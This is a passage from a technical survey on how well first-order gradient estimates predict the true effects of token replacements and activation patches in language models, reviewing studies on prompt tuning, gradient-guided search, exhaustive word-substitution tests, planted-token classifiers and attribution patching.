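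A weighted average of token embeddings lies in their convex hull, the set of all such averages, but the middle of the hull can be far from every token. Most pairs of token embeddings are close to perpendicular, and the midpoint of two perpendicular embeddings of length 1 is 0.71 from each. This weakens Wu and colleagues' defense of mixtures, which is that a weighted average remains within the range of inputs familiar to the model. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which trains models to reason with mixtures, likewise notes that not all points in the hull are equally accessible to the model.

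Training on non-token vectors can change how a model responds to them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues studied models that reason by feeding their last internal vector back in as the next input. When they fine-tuned an existing GPT-2 model this way, it solved 99.0 per cent of a set of logic puzzles and did equally well without the extra vectors. But a two-layer model trained from scratch with such vectors solved 94.5 per cent of similar puzzles with them and 13.8 per cent without them. Its vectors also showed signs of representing several possible next steps at once. A model can therefore learn to use points between tokens, but the training of the ordinary models in these experiments did little to encourage this.

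### Small shifts that change the prediction

A mixture of two token embeddings lies on the path from one token to a real replacement, but gradient descent can move an embedding in whatever direction changes the output fastest, even if no token lies in that direction.

An informal experiment gave ModernBERT-large, a model that fills in missing words, the sentence "The animal that says bark is a" followed by a blank. Gradient descent moved the embeddings until the model's prediction was almost the same as when "neigh" replaced "bark", a change that makes "horse" the natural answer. The vector for "bark" moved a distance of 0.8, although the embedding of "neigh" was about 2.5 away, and "bark" was still the nearest token to the moved vector.

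The vector had moved more towards "neigh" than towards any other token, but the cosine between its movement and the direction of "neigh" was only about 0.3, so it had covered about a tenth of the distance in that direction. Over 64 examples, the difference between the predicted and desired outputs again fell nearly to zero, and no token in the sentences moved much more than the others. The same method worked in Llama-3.2-1B from random starting vectors. The average divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) fell below 0.01 in fewer than 1,000 steps.

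Since all the word vectors could shift at once, several small shifts may have combined to change the prediction. The experiment also didn't compare these shifts with random ones of the same length. It therefore shows that effective small shifts exist, but not that they are common.

### Learned prompts with unrelated nearest words

In *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues tested more systematically whether the nearest tokens explain what a vector does. They used prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and uses gradient descent to find a few vectors that make the model perform a task when placed next to the input text. These vectors don't correspond to words, so researchers sometimes try to interpret each one by finding its nearest token.

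Khashabi and colleagues chose 62 texts that had nothing to do with the task. Some were instructions for other tasks, and the rest were random sentences. For each text, they started the search at its token embeddings and added a penalty on the distance from them:

$$\text{task loss} + 0.01 \times \text{average squared distance from the chosen text}.$$

For each vector, they then found the token with the largest dot product. The table gives GPT-2 Large's average accuracy with and without the penalty, and the overlap between the nearest words and the chosen text, where 100 means the same words.

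| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9 |
| Type of answer to a question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1 |

Input vectors that make the model classify reviews correctly can be nearest to words that describe a different task, so the nearest words don't reliably describe what the vectors do. If a researcher takes a step along the gradient and then chooses the nearest token, that token may therefore have none of the step's effect.

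Longer prompts and larger models made it easier to find such vectors. With a four-token text, the vectors stayed accurate only if the overlap fell below 60. GPT-2 Large has 1,280 numbers per embedding, so a search over four vectors can adjust 5,120 numbers, while one over 14 vectors can adjust 17,920. With more numbers to adjust, each vector can probably stay closer to its starting token.

Khashabi and colleagues found the nearest token by dot product, which favours embeddings with large norms and so may not choose the token at the smallest distance. We therefore can't tell from their results how far the vectors moved compared with the distance between tokens. But the results do show that two sets of vectors can have almost the same nearest words and still make the model do different things.

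### More than a thousand tokens in one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) looked for the largest effect a single input vector can have. They placed one vector before a text and adjusted it by gradient descent so that the model would predict the text as accurately as possible. They trained a separate vector for each text and kept the model's parameters fixed.

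A text counted as successfully stored if the model predicted at least 99 per cent of its tokens correctly. The longest such texts had 80 tokens for Pythia-160M, 512 for Llama-3.2-1B and 1,568 for Llama-3.1-8B. The model received the correct earlier tokens before predicting each new one, so a wrong prediction could not cause errors later in the text.

Because the model can guess part of an ordinary text without help, Kuratov and colleagues also tried sequences of random words. Llama-3.1-8B could still reproduce 792 tokens. They found no sign that the model had memorised the ordinary texts during training, since stories published after its release gave the same maximum of 1,568 tokens.

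They also measured how much the vector reduced uncertainty about the text, in bits. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average reduction for passages from books was 4,866 bits. Choosing one token from this model's vocabulary of 128,256 can supply at most 17 bits. The vector supplied nearly 290 times as much information as any single token could, and it can make the network do things that no token at that position could.

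Kuratov and colleagues' results don't describe how the output changes near a token embedding. Their search had no penalty on distance, so the vectors it found could be far from all tokens, where a gradient at a real word provides little information. The researchers say the nature of these vectors remains largely unclear.

### Why these directions are not typical

Training on text doesn't directly train the model to keep its output stable at vectors that no text produces, and in principle the model's outputs on text don't determine the gradient. Even so, most directions away from a token may not have a large effect on the output. The experiments above used gradient descent, which searches for the rare directions that do.

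A small step of length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient $g$ changes the output by about $\varepsilon\|g\|$. In a random direction in $d$ dimensions, the typical change is only

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\|g\|}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

Llama-3.1-8B's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so an optimised step changes the model's output about 64 times as much as a typical random step of the same length. If all the vectors of a 14-token prompt in GPT-2 Large can move, the ratio is about 134. Gradient descent also recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can adjust its direction as the function curves. The whole search can therefore change the output much more than the first gradient predicts.

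The direction from one token to another is neither optimised nor random. For comparison, if the directions from a token to all others in Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens were random, the largest cosine with the gradient would be about 0.07. If the gradient had length 10 and every other token were at distance 1.4, the first-order estimates would be as follows.

| Movement of length 1.4 | Estimated change in output |
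|---|---|
| Along the gradient | 14 |
| To the best of 128,256 tokens | about 1 |
| To a typical token | about 0.2 in either direction |

Real tokens may match the gradient better than this, because training adjusts the embeddings and the rest of the network together. In the example with "bark", the movement pointed more towards "neigh" than towards any other token. But even a cosine of 0.3 would give an estimate of only 4.2, less than a third of the largest possible change.

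## Experiments comparing gradient estimates with real token replacements

One forward pass on the edited text is enough to check a first-order estimate. The published comparisons seem to contradict each other, partly because they measure different things. Some test whether the estimate predicts the size of one replacement's effect, some whether it ranks the candidate tokens for a position correctly, and some only whether gradients show which positions matter.

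A score can do well on one of these tests and badly on the others. In an invented example that shows this, a classifier is given the text "a good film", and we compare the estimated and true changes in its output for five replacements.

| Replacement | First-order estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| "good" → "great" | +0.01 | +1.0 |
| "good" → "bad" | −0.05 | −6.0 |
| "good" → "dull" | −0.08 | −5.0 |
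| "film" → "movie" | +0.001 | +0.1 |
| "film" → "book" | −0.002 | −0.2 |

The estimates are roughly 60 to 120 times too small, as can happen when a function is saturated. They also rank the candidates wrongly, because "dull" has the lowest estimate but "bad" causes the largest actual drop. Yet they correctly show that "good" matters more than "film", which may be enough for highlighting important words.

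Many studies report a correlation between gradient scores and true effects. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the correlation unchanged, so even a very high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size.

### Ranking candidate replacements

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) tested the ranking in *ADAPT* on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They were searching for short texts that strongly activate one feature inside the model. The features came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to reconstruct a model's internal vectors from a few active directions out of about 16,000. One of these directions responds to text about magnets.

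In the usual gradient-guided search, a program computes the scores for every token at every position of a starting prompt. It picks a position at random and samples replacements from the best-ranked tokens. Then it runs the model on each edited prompt and keeps the best one.

Cardoso and colleagues chose 50 features to represent different layers and levels of difficulty. For each feature, they took the prompts saved during the most and least successful of six parallel searches. At each step they tried 64 replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient scores, and another 64 sampled from the model's own predictions. They recorded the gradient rank of every replacement that increased the feature's activation.

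Improvements were spread almost evenly over the 1,024 ranks of gradient-chosen replacements, but the largest came disproportionately from the top ranks.

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the shortlist contains only the best-scoring 0.4 per cent. Improvements were spread evenly across the ranks within the shortlist, but when Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, they found more improvements at the better ranks. The gradient therefore seems to separate promising regions of the vocabulary from unpromising ones, but not to order the tokens within a promising region.

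Many of the improvements found by sampling replacements from the model's predictions had very good gradient ranks, but the gradient had ranked a second group among the most harmful choices available. This second group was mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. Models predict punctuation often, so the group's size partly reflects how often the experiment tried such tokens. Still, a search that considered only the best gradient ranks would have missed these improvements.

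These results explain why search programs test their candidates with real forward passes instead of simply taking the one with the best gradient score. Suppose that one in 100 random replacements helps, compared with one in 20 from the gradient's shortlist. With 32 independent candidates per step, using the shortlist raises the chance of at least one improvement from 28 to 81 per cent. A noisy estimate is therefore very useful as a filter if the final choice is based on real forward passes. For the same reason, a successful search is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

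Cardoso and colleagues also compared gradient-guided search with a gradient-free method that extends prompts with tokens that are likely under the model. Over 486 features, gradient-guided search reached the higher activation in 56.4 per cent of cases. It did better in the first layers and slightly worse in the last ones, as we would expect if non-linearity builds up from layer to layer, which Backour found for mixtures of words. Cardoso and colleagues' own method, which alternates between gradient-chosen and model-sampled replacements, beat the purely gradient-guided search on 70.4 per cent of features. It also starts from better prompts, which may explain part of its advantage.

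Features are a demanding test of gradient estimates because some respond to only one token, and the gradient at a different token may not reveal that response. A class probability in a text classifier usually responds to a wider range of words.

### Comparison with exhaustive search

Researchers can test every single-word replacement on a small classifier. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) tried each of the about 30,000 words in a BERT classifier's vocabulary at every position in a sentence and recorded which words changed the prediction. A news item of average length, 43 words, requires about 1.3 million forward passes. The full measurement took 197 hours on one GPU for news topics and 115 hours for film reviews.

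They compared this with a search guided by first-order estimates. The program sorts all replacements by the estimated log probability of the correct class, tests them in ascending order, and stops after a fixed number of consecutive failures. It then tries words that have already changed the prediction for many other sentences of the same class.

In the exhaustive search, substituting the vocabulary word at some position changed the prediction for 9.1 per cent of the pairs of a news item and a word. For film reviews, the figure was 16.2 per cent. Assuming that both sets of figures describe the same sentences, the guided search appears to have found 8.5 per cent for news and 13.6 per cent for reviews, or about 93 and 84 per cent of the successful pairs. This success comes partly from the second stage, which uses information from other sentences as well as the gradient.

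This looks much better than the result for features in Gemma, but the task was easier. At 9.1 per cent, a typical news item has about 2,700 words that would change its prediction in at least one position. The search only had to find as many of them as possible, in any order, and could test thousands of candidates. Its success shows that the estimate is good at narrowing down a vocabulary, but not that it can pick the best word or predict how far the probability will fall.

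Xu and colleagues also found a better place to take the gradient. Instead of differentiating at the original word, they replaced it with BERT's mask token, ran the model, and took the gradient there. The estimate for a new word $w$ at position $k$ is then

$$\log p(\text{masked text}) + g_{\text{mask}} \cdot (e_w - e_{\text{mask}}).$$

The first term is exact, so the linear approximation only has to estimate the effect of inserting the new word, not removing the old one. This takes one forward and backward pass per position instead of one for the whole text, but given the same total time, it came closer to the exhaustive result. The classifiers were based on BERT, which had learned to fill in masked words before being trained to classify text. Most current language models have no mask token.

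### Correlations with deleting a token

Researchers often test whether gradients find the important positions by deleting one token at a time and measuring the change in the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, did this with recurrent text classifiers that used attention. They found that gradient scores and deletion effects generally agreed better with each other than either did with the attention weights. They made the comparison to question whether attention weights explain a model's output.

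*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) applies a similar test to Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, comparing integrated gradients with the effects of removing tokens. When it includes every token in ten randomly selected responses, the correlation is lower than in its main comparison. The paper suggests that this is because most tokens have low scores, so noise affects the correlation more.

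Equally accurate scores can give very different correlations depending on which tokens are selected. Suppose that each score equals the true effect plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If we select tokens whose true effects have a standard deviation of 3, the correlation is $\sqrt{9/10}$, or 0.95. If we include all tokens and the standard deviation of the true effects drops to 0.5, the correlation is $\sqrt{0.25/1.25}$, or 0.45. Correlations from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies select tokens in the same way. The shortlist in Gemma 2 may have had the same problem, since tokens with similarly good scores are hard to rank.

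Other studies compare several gradient scores. *Jacobian Scopes* reports token-removal tests on six language models and two datasets. Two of its scores significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations. One measures a token's influence on the whole distribution of next-token probabilities, and the other measures its influence on how uncertain that distribution is. The choice of output to differentiate therefore also affects how well a gradient score finds influential tokens. However, a score that outperforms the alternatives can still poorly predict the effect of any single token.

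Noise can also distort tests that delete tokens in order of their scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that small amounts of noise can swap the order of words with similar scores. The problem is worse for methods that spread their scores over many words than for methods that highlight only a few.

### Whether deletion is a fair test

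Deleting "good" from "a good film" leaves normal English, but deleting "a" doesn't. The model may then react to the ungrammatical sentence as well as to the missing word, which is a reasonable objection to using deletion to measure a word's importance.

Despite this objection, the measurement gives the exact change in the model's output when a writer deletes the word. The shortened text is still text, and the model's output on it doesn't depend on how the network behaves between token embeddings.

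A more serious problem with these comparisons is that the score and the edit involve different changes. Gradient times input estimates the effect of setting a token's embedding to zero, whereas deletion moves every later word one position forward instead of changing one embedding at a fixed position. A low correlation between the two could therefore mean that the linear approximation is poor, or only that the numbers describe different edits. Comparing the first-order estimate for a specific replacement with the true effect of the same replacement avoids this ambiguity.

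According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), many implementations replace a deleted token with a baseline token to keep the text the same length. But it isn't obvious which token stands for missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that ordinary language models have no such token, because they never learned to treat a zero vector or a padding token as a missing word. It studies a diffusion language model, whose mask token does stand for missing information because the model learns to fill in masked tokens at every position.

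The model was trained on only the two ends of the straight line from the mask embedding to a word's embedding. The points between them are non-token vectors, as they are for any other pair of tokens, so the paper is wrong when it goes further and describes the line as a path of states on which the model was trained.

The choice of edit can also change which explanation method looks better. *ICE* (2026) tests explanations both by deleting words and by replacing them with text retrieved from elsewhere. On language inference with Llama 3.2, the win rate of attention scores fell from 86.4 per cent with deletion to 42.6 per cent with retrieved text, while the win rate of gradient scores rose. On long film reviews, the same model had a win rate of 71.3 per cent with deletion and 91.8 per cent with retrieved text. *ICE* suggests that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged input. Any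 claim that gradients agree or disagree with word importance should therefore specify the edit used to define importance.

### Planting words that decide the answer

Bastings and colleagues built classifiers for which they knew the important words in advance, so they didn't have to rely on deletion. They invented new tokens and inserted them at random positions in copies of ordinary texts. In the simplest version, one token meant the correct label was 0 and another meant it was 1. In a harder version, the label token determined the label only if a second special token was also present. In another, both label tokens appeared and their order determined the label.

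They added these copies to the training data, increasing its size by 20 per cent, and trained BERT and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, on film reviews and on comments that might be toxic. The resulting classifiers were at least 99.7 per cent accurate on new texts with planted tokens. Classifiers trained on the original data alone scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing, so the planted tokens must have determined the predictions.

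A gradient score passes the test if it ranks the planted tokens above all the others. The table shows the share of planted tokens at the top of the ranking, averaged over three datasets and three kinds of cue, with the lowest and highest of the nine results in brackets. For integrated gradients, the baseline is the mask token in BERT and the unknown-word token in the LSTM.

| Score | BERT | LSTM |
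|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.98 (0.87–1.00) | 0.61 (0.37–1.00) |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) | 0.82 (0.35–1.00) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 (0.47–0.99) | 0.84 (0.71–1.00) |

In BERT, gradient length, the simplest score, found the planted tokens almost every time, while gradient times input often missed them. In the LSTM, gradient times input was the better of the two. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, make its gradients less noisy. Gradient times input may have failed in BERT because the model's first normalisation makes this score almost zero for the whole input vector.

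Integrated gradients with the zero vector as baseline didn't help. In BERT, they gave the same results as gradient times input, whether the path had 100 steps or 1,000. Liu, Meng and colleagues got different results for BERT, so the benefit of more steps seems to depend on the task and how the benefit is measured.

These experiments also show that a score can find the right position and still be useless for predicting how much the output will change. In a two-class model whose probability is a sigmoid of one logit, the gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the logit times $p(1-p)$. At a probability of 0.999, this factor is about 0.001, so the probability's gradient is about a thousand times shorter than the logit's at every position, but the ranking of positions by gradient length is the same. Bastings and colleagues likewise found that choosing the probability or the logit made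 little difference to how well gradient length identified the right positions.

Gradient length can identify the planted token as important, but it doesn't show which replacements would change the label. The other label token would reverse the prediction, while most ordinary words would not. The planted tokens were also unusually decisive. In an ordinary review, many words contribute a little, and no experimenter knows how to rank them correctly by importance.

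The same study also compared ways of removing words in LIME, a method that hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. On average, LIME found the planted tokens more reliably when it replaced words with another token than when it erased them. In most settings, BERT's token for unknown words worked better than its mask token. Bastings and colleagues think this is because the classifier's final training included unknown words but no mask tokens. A replacement token seems to work best when the model has learned to treat it as uninformative for the task.

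### Proposing an edit, then accepting or rejecting it

Some algorithms use the first-order estimate to suggest an edit and then correct for the estimate's errors. *Oops I Took a Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to sampling each discrete input $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{f(x)}$, where $f$ could be a score for how natural a text is.

At each step, the program computes the first-order estimate $\hat\Delta$ for every possible single replacement and chooses one at random, with probability

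$$q(x \to x') = \frac{e^{\hat\Delta_{x \to x'}/2}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It then runs the model on $x'$ and accepts the edit with probability $\min(1, r)$. The standard formula for $r$, the Metropolis–Hastings ratio, compares the two inputs' scores and the chances of proposing the edit in each direction. If $\Delta$ is the true replacement effect, $\delta$ the jump between the embeddings, and $g$ and $g'$ the gradients before and after the edit, it becomes

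$$\log r = \Delta - \tfrac{1}{2}(g + g') \cdot \delta + \log \frac{Z(x)}{Z(x')} .$$

Rejections correct the frequencies, so in the long run the program samples from the right distribution even if the estimates are poor. But poor estimates can make the long run very long. Grathwohl and colleagues prove that, compared with a sampler that knows the true effects, the loss of efficiency is limited to a factor of

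$$e^{-\frac{1}{2} L D^2},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes and $D$ is the length of the longest jump. If $LD^2$ is 1, the guaranteed efficiency is 61 per cent of that of the exact sampler. If it is 10, the guarantee falls to 0.7 per cent. Their main experiments used models of images, proteins and physical systems, not language models.

The acceptance rate on text can be a misleading test of the estimate, as the formula for $r$ shows. The first two terms are the true effect minus the average of the slopes at the two ends. This is the error of the trapezoid rule, which is zero for every quadratic function. So if $Z$ is the same for both texts, the program always accepts an edit along the earlier curve $\phi(t) = 4t(1-t)$, even though the first-order estimate there is badly wrong.

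Saturation has the opposite effect on the proposals. Suppose that an edit raises $f$ by 9.95 along an S-shaped curve with a slope of only 0.30 at each end. A sampler using the true effect would give the edit a weight of $e^{4.98}$, or about 145, but one using the gradient estimate gives it a weight of 1.16. The second sampler therefore rarely proposes one of the best edits, even though it would almost certainly accept it. The acceptance rate doesn't reflect this omission because it covers only the edits that are proposed.

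However, the sampler produces better evidence as a by-product. It computes both the estimated and the true effect of each proposed edit, so a researcher could save both values and compare them. This sample would over-represent edits with high estimates, but adding some randomly chosen edits would correct for that.

### A reward for every token

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rely on the estimate in a training method without checking it against real replacements. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, they start with a reward model that scores each step of a language model's reasoning. A step may contain hundreds of tokens, and they want to give the most influential ones a larger share of the reward or penalty.

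They define a token's influence as the change in the score when a null token replaces it. Measuring this would take one forward pass per token, so they use the first-order estimate. They divide the absolute value of each estimate by the sum of these values within the step, and use the results to distribute an additional reward.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved an average of 48.0 per cent of the problems in seven mathematics sets after training with rewards for correct final answers only. Adding the same reward to every token of a step raised the average to 50.6 per cent, and distributing an additional share by estimated influence raised it to 53.8 per cent.

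But this doesn't tell us how closely the estimates match the true effects. The paper doesn't compare the method with randomly assigned weights, so some of the gain might come from uneven rewards in general. When Wu, Tan and colleagues also used the sign of the estimate, giving less reward to tokens that seemed to lower the score, the result was only 52.6 per cent. They suspect an imbalance between positive and negative terms. Another possible reason is that the signs are often wrong, which they could have checked with a few hundred forward passes on real replacements.

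The choice of null token also affected the result:

| Null token | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Average of all token embeddings | 52.5% |
| Zero vector | 51.4% |
| Token that ends a response | 50.3% |

Wu, Tan and colleagues argue that the average and the zero vector may make the estimate less reliable because they are unfamiliar inputs. However, the method never runs the reward model on the null token. The estimate is $g \cdot e_v - g \cdot e_{\text{null}}$, and the gradient $g$ at the real token is the same for all four choices, so each choice only subtracts a different number from the token's score. The padding token's advantage therefore can't come from the model behaving more reliably on that input, though the linear approximation may happen to be more accurate in its direction.

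### Synonyms instead of an infinitesimal change

Users of closed models can't compute gradients. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) first define a token's sensitivity much like a gradient: the change in the distribution of the model's answers divided by the size of the change to the token, as that size approaches zero. Since tokens are discrete, they then swap the token for near neighbours instead of taking the limit.

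They describe the replacements as neighbours in an embedding space, but in their experiments they asked GPT-4 for synonyms. For "senior" it gave "top-tier", "high-ranking" and "upper-level". Using synonyms avoids near neighbours with a different meaning, such as "West" for "East". The final score is the average true effect of a few chosen replacements. It isn't divided by the distance between the words, so it no longer approximates a slope.

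Because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, Rauba and colleagues sample many answers before and after each replacement. They convert the answers to vectors and test whether the two groups differ more than chance would explain. With 40 answers per prompt and three synonyms per word, a prompt of 100 different words would require about 12,000 additional answers. This takes far more computation than a gradient, but every answer is the model's response to a real text.

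The scores measure something narrower than a word's importance. In a medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. This suggests that the model's advice stayed stable when those words were replaced with synonyms, but it doesn't show that the words were unimportant, since a word with a different meaning might have changed the diagnosis. The rankings also differed greatly between models, with a correlation of only 0.14 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on this prompt.

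## Measurements of curvature along a token replacement, and corrections for it

Comparing estimates with real replacements shows how large the errors are, but not where in the network they arise. Evidence about where they arise comes from attribution patching, which applies the same linear approximation to internal vectors. Attribution patching estimates the effect that activation patching measures exactly. In activation patching, the researcher replaces an internal vector with its value from another text and runs the rest of the model.

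### From a token replacement to a patch

Suppose two texts differ only at position $i$, where the first has token $v$ and the second has token $w$. Before the first layer, the vector at that position is the token embedding plus the position vector $p_i$. Patching it changes $e_v + p_i$ to $e_w + p_i$, just as replacing the token does, so activation patching gives the true replacement effect. Attribution patching gives $g_i \cdot (e_w - e_v)$.

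Deeper in the network, attention has already copied some information about the token to later positions. Patching the vector at position $i$ changes only the information at that position, so it reproduces only part of the effect of replacing the token. To reproduce the full effect, the researcher would have to patch every later position too. Patching the output of a single attention head (one of several parallel attention units in a layer) reproduces an even smaller part.

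A linear approximation made at a deeper layer also covers only the layers after it, because the patched vector comes from running the second text and already includes the earlier layers' effect on the new token. Errors measured there will often understate the error at the token embedding.

The researcher has to run the edited text to obtain the patch, so the edit's total effect is known from the start. Attribution patching is useful for finding which components carry that effect. Measuring each component's contribution exactly takes another forward pass, and Kramár and colleagues calculate that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

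### An early comparison

Syed, Rager and Conmy (*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, 2023) used the estimates to search for circuits, small sets of connections that perform a particular task. They estimated the effect of patching every connection and kept those with the largest estimates. On two of three tasks, this was better at recovering circuits that people had already mapped than a much slower method based on real patches.

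The estimates themselves were poor. Syed and colleagues compared them with real patches in a small model that completes Python docstrings, the comments that describe a function's arguments. The $R^2$ was 0.27, so the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the true effects. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, from which they infer that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

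That inference doesn't hold if the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, because its slope is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation is $\sqrt{0.27}$, or 0.52, so the ratio is 1.02, and the estimates and true effects were about equally spread out. Swapping the two variables in the fit would give a slope of about 0.51, which by the same reasoning would suggest that the estimates are half as large as the true effects.

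Their test of individual connections is more convincing. For the connection with the largest estimate, they gradually moved the vector from its original value to the patched one. The curve was concave, so its slope kept falling, and its initial value overstated the whole change. They found the same for the other outliers. This is the opposite of the saturated curve from "bad" to "good", which starts almost flat.

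Syed and colleagues also point out that the first-order estimate is useless when the output is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. The divergence is zero before any edit and can't be negative, so the original text is at its minimum and the gradient there is zero. The first-order estimate is therefore zero for every replacement, however much the replacement would change the predictions. The curvature term is the first that can be nonzero.

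### A test without layer normalisation

Layer normalisation was an obvious possible cause of the errors, since the gradient doesn't reflect changes that only lengthen or shorten its input vector. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had called it "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for attribution patching. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by removing layer normalisation from GPT-2.

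They replaced the standard deviation in each normalisation with a fixed average, which makes the operation linear. Doing this everywhere at once ruined the model, so they changed one normalisation at a time and fine-tuned the model in between. GPT-2 Small then had a loss of 3.08 on web text, compared with 3.01 for a copy that they fine-tuned for just as long with its normalisation intact.

One check compared linear estimates of each attention head's direct effect on the logits with the actual effect, which only the final normalisation makes nonlinear. The estimates were off by 49 per cent of the average effect in the original model and had zero error in the model without normalisation.

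Removing normalisation did not make attribution patching more accurate. Baroni and colleagues used 480 prompts in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. They patched the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output, before each layer. A patch before the first layer is a token replacement. For each layer, they subtracted the total error in the model without normalisation from that in the fine-tuned copy. The difference averaged −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers, so the error was slightly larger on average without normalisation. They conclude that the errors probably come from other non-linear parts of the transformer.

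The test covers one small model and one task. Fine-tuning may also have changed the other layers to make up for the missing normalisation, so the test doesn't prove that normalisation causes no error in the original GPT-2. But the result makes it unlikely that researchers could get accurate estimates just by choosing or training models without normalisation.

### Errors in larger models

Zhang and Wang made the broadest measurements, on seven models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used three kinds of prompt. The first is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary"; the altered text swaps the names. The second asks for a plausible end date for a war that began in a given year, and the third asks for a fact. In the second and third kinds, they replaced the token at position 3 with a random one from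 the vocabulary.

The output was the log probability of the correct next token. For each prompt, Zhang and Wang took the five attention heads with the largest true patching effects, averaged the absolute errors of the estimated effects, and divided that average by the range of the true effects. The table shows the result as a percentage for nine of their fourteen combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | First-order estimate | With curvature term | Five steps with curvature | Ten-step integration |
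|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, dates | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, dates | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

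The first-order error depended more on the task than on the size of the model, ranging from 15 to 22 per cent for names and from 42 to 69 per cent for facts. This may be partly because a random token is usually a more drastic change than another name, but the prompts differ in other ways too. The lowest figure is doubtful. Zhang and Wang left two cells in that row empty because Gemma's tokenizer splits two-digit numbers and so doesn't suit the task, but they don't explain how they obtained the other two.

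First-order estimates look much more accurate for the typical head than for the five most important ones. Over all heads in Pythia-410M, the median error on factual prompts was 4.1 per cent. When Zhang and Wang patched the residual stream, which is closer to replacing a token, the median error was 45.4 per cent in Pythia-410M and 42.1 per cent in GPT-2. First-order estimates therefore seem accurate for small parts of a replacement and poor for large ones, as we would expect from Taylor's formula.

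### Where the curvature arises

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patched component and not from the component itself. Their evidence concerns neurons. A neuron computes a number $z$, applies an activation function $f$ to it, and passes $a = f(z)$ to the rest of the network. If $M$ is the model's output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2 M}{dz^2} = \underbrace{M'(a)\, f''(z)}_{\text{from the neuron}} + \underbrace{M''(a)\, f'(z)^2}_{\text{from the rest of the network}} .$$

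They found that the left-hand side was 2 to 66 times larger than $f''(z)$, with a correlation of only 0.04 between the two. Correcting the estimate with $f''(z)$ produced errors above 750 per cent. However, $f''(z)$ describes how the neuron's output curves. To describe the model's output, it must be multiplied by $M'(a)$, which the correction they describe leaves out. A mismatch would therefore not be surprising even if all the curvature came from the neuron.

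Another of their results, however, suggests that most of the error for neurons comes from the activation function at the patched component. They patched some neurons before the activation function and some after it. For a given neuron, both patches pass the same new value of $a$ to the rest of the network, so the true effect and the downstream curvature are the same. Yet the median error in Pythia-410M was 35.2 per cent for patches before the activation function and 4.3 per cent for patches after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 35.4 and 6.2 per cent.

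This dispute doesn't affect token embeddings. An embedding has no activation function of its own, so all the curvature comes from the layers after it, which for a token replacement are the whole network. Zhang and Wang also estimated how quickly the Hessian changes during a patch. In GPT-2, the median was 0.065 for heads in the first layer and 0.0001 for heads in the last, so curvature measured at the starting point was least representative of the whole path for heads near the input. Gemma-2-2B showed no clear trend.

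For 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, using the raw logit as the output instead of the log probability reduced the error only a little, from 40.9 to 33.3 per cent. The final softmax thus added some curvature, but most of the error arose before it.

### Adding the curvature term

A natural correction is to compute the curvature term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$ and add it to the estimate. For an embedding with 1,024 numbers, the Hessian has more than a million entries, but the term requires only the vector $H\delta$. Since $\delta$ is fixed,

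$$H\delta = \nabla (g \cdot \delta),$$

so a second backward pass through the gradient calculation gives this vector directly. Its dot product with $\delta$, halved, is the curvature term. On Pythia-410M, the whole calculation took 2.8 times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

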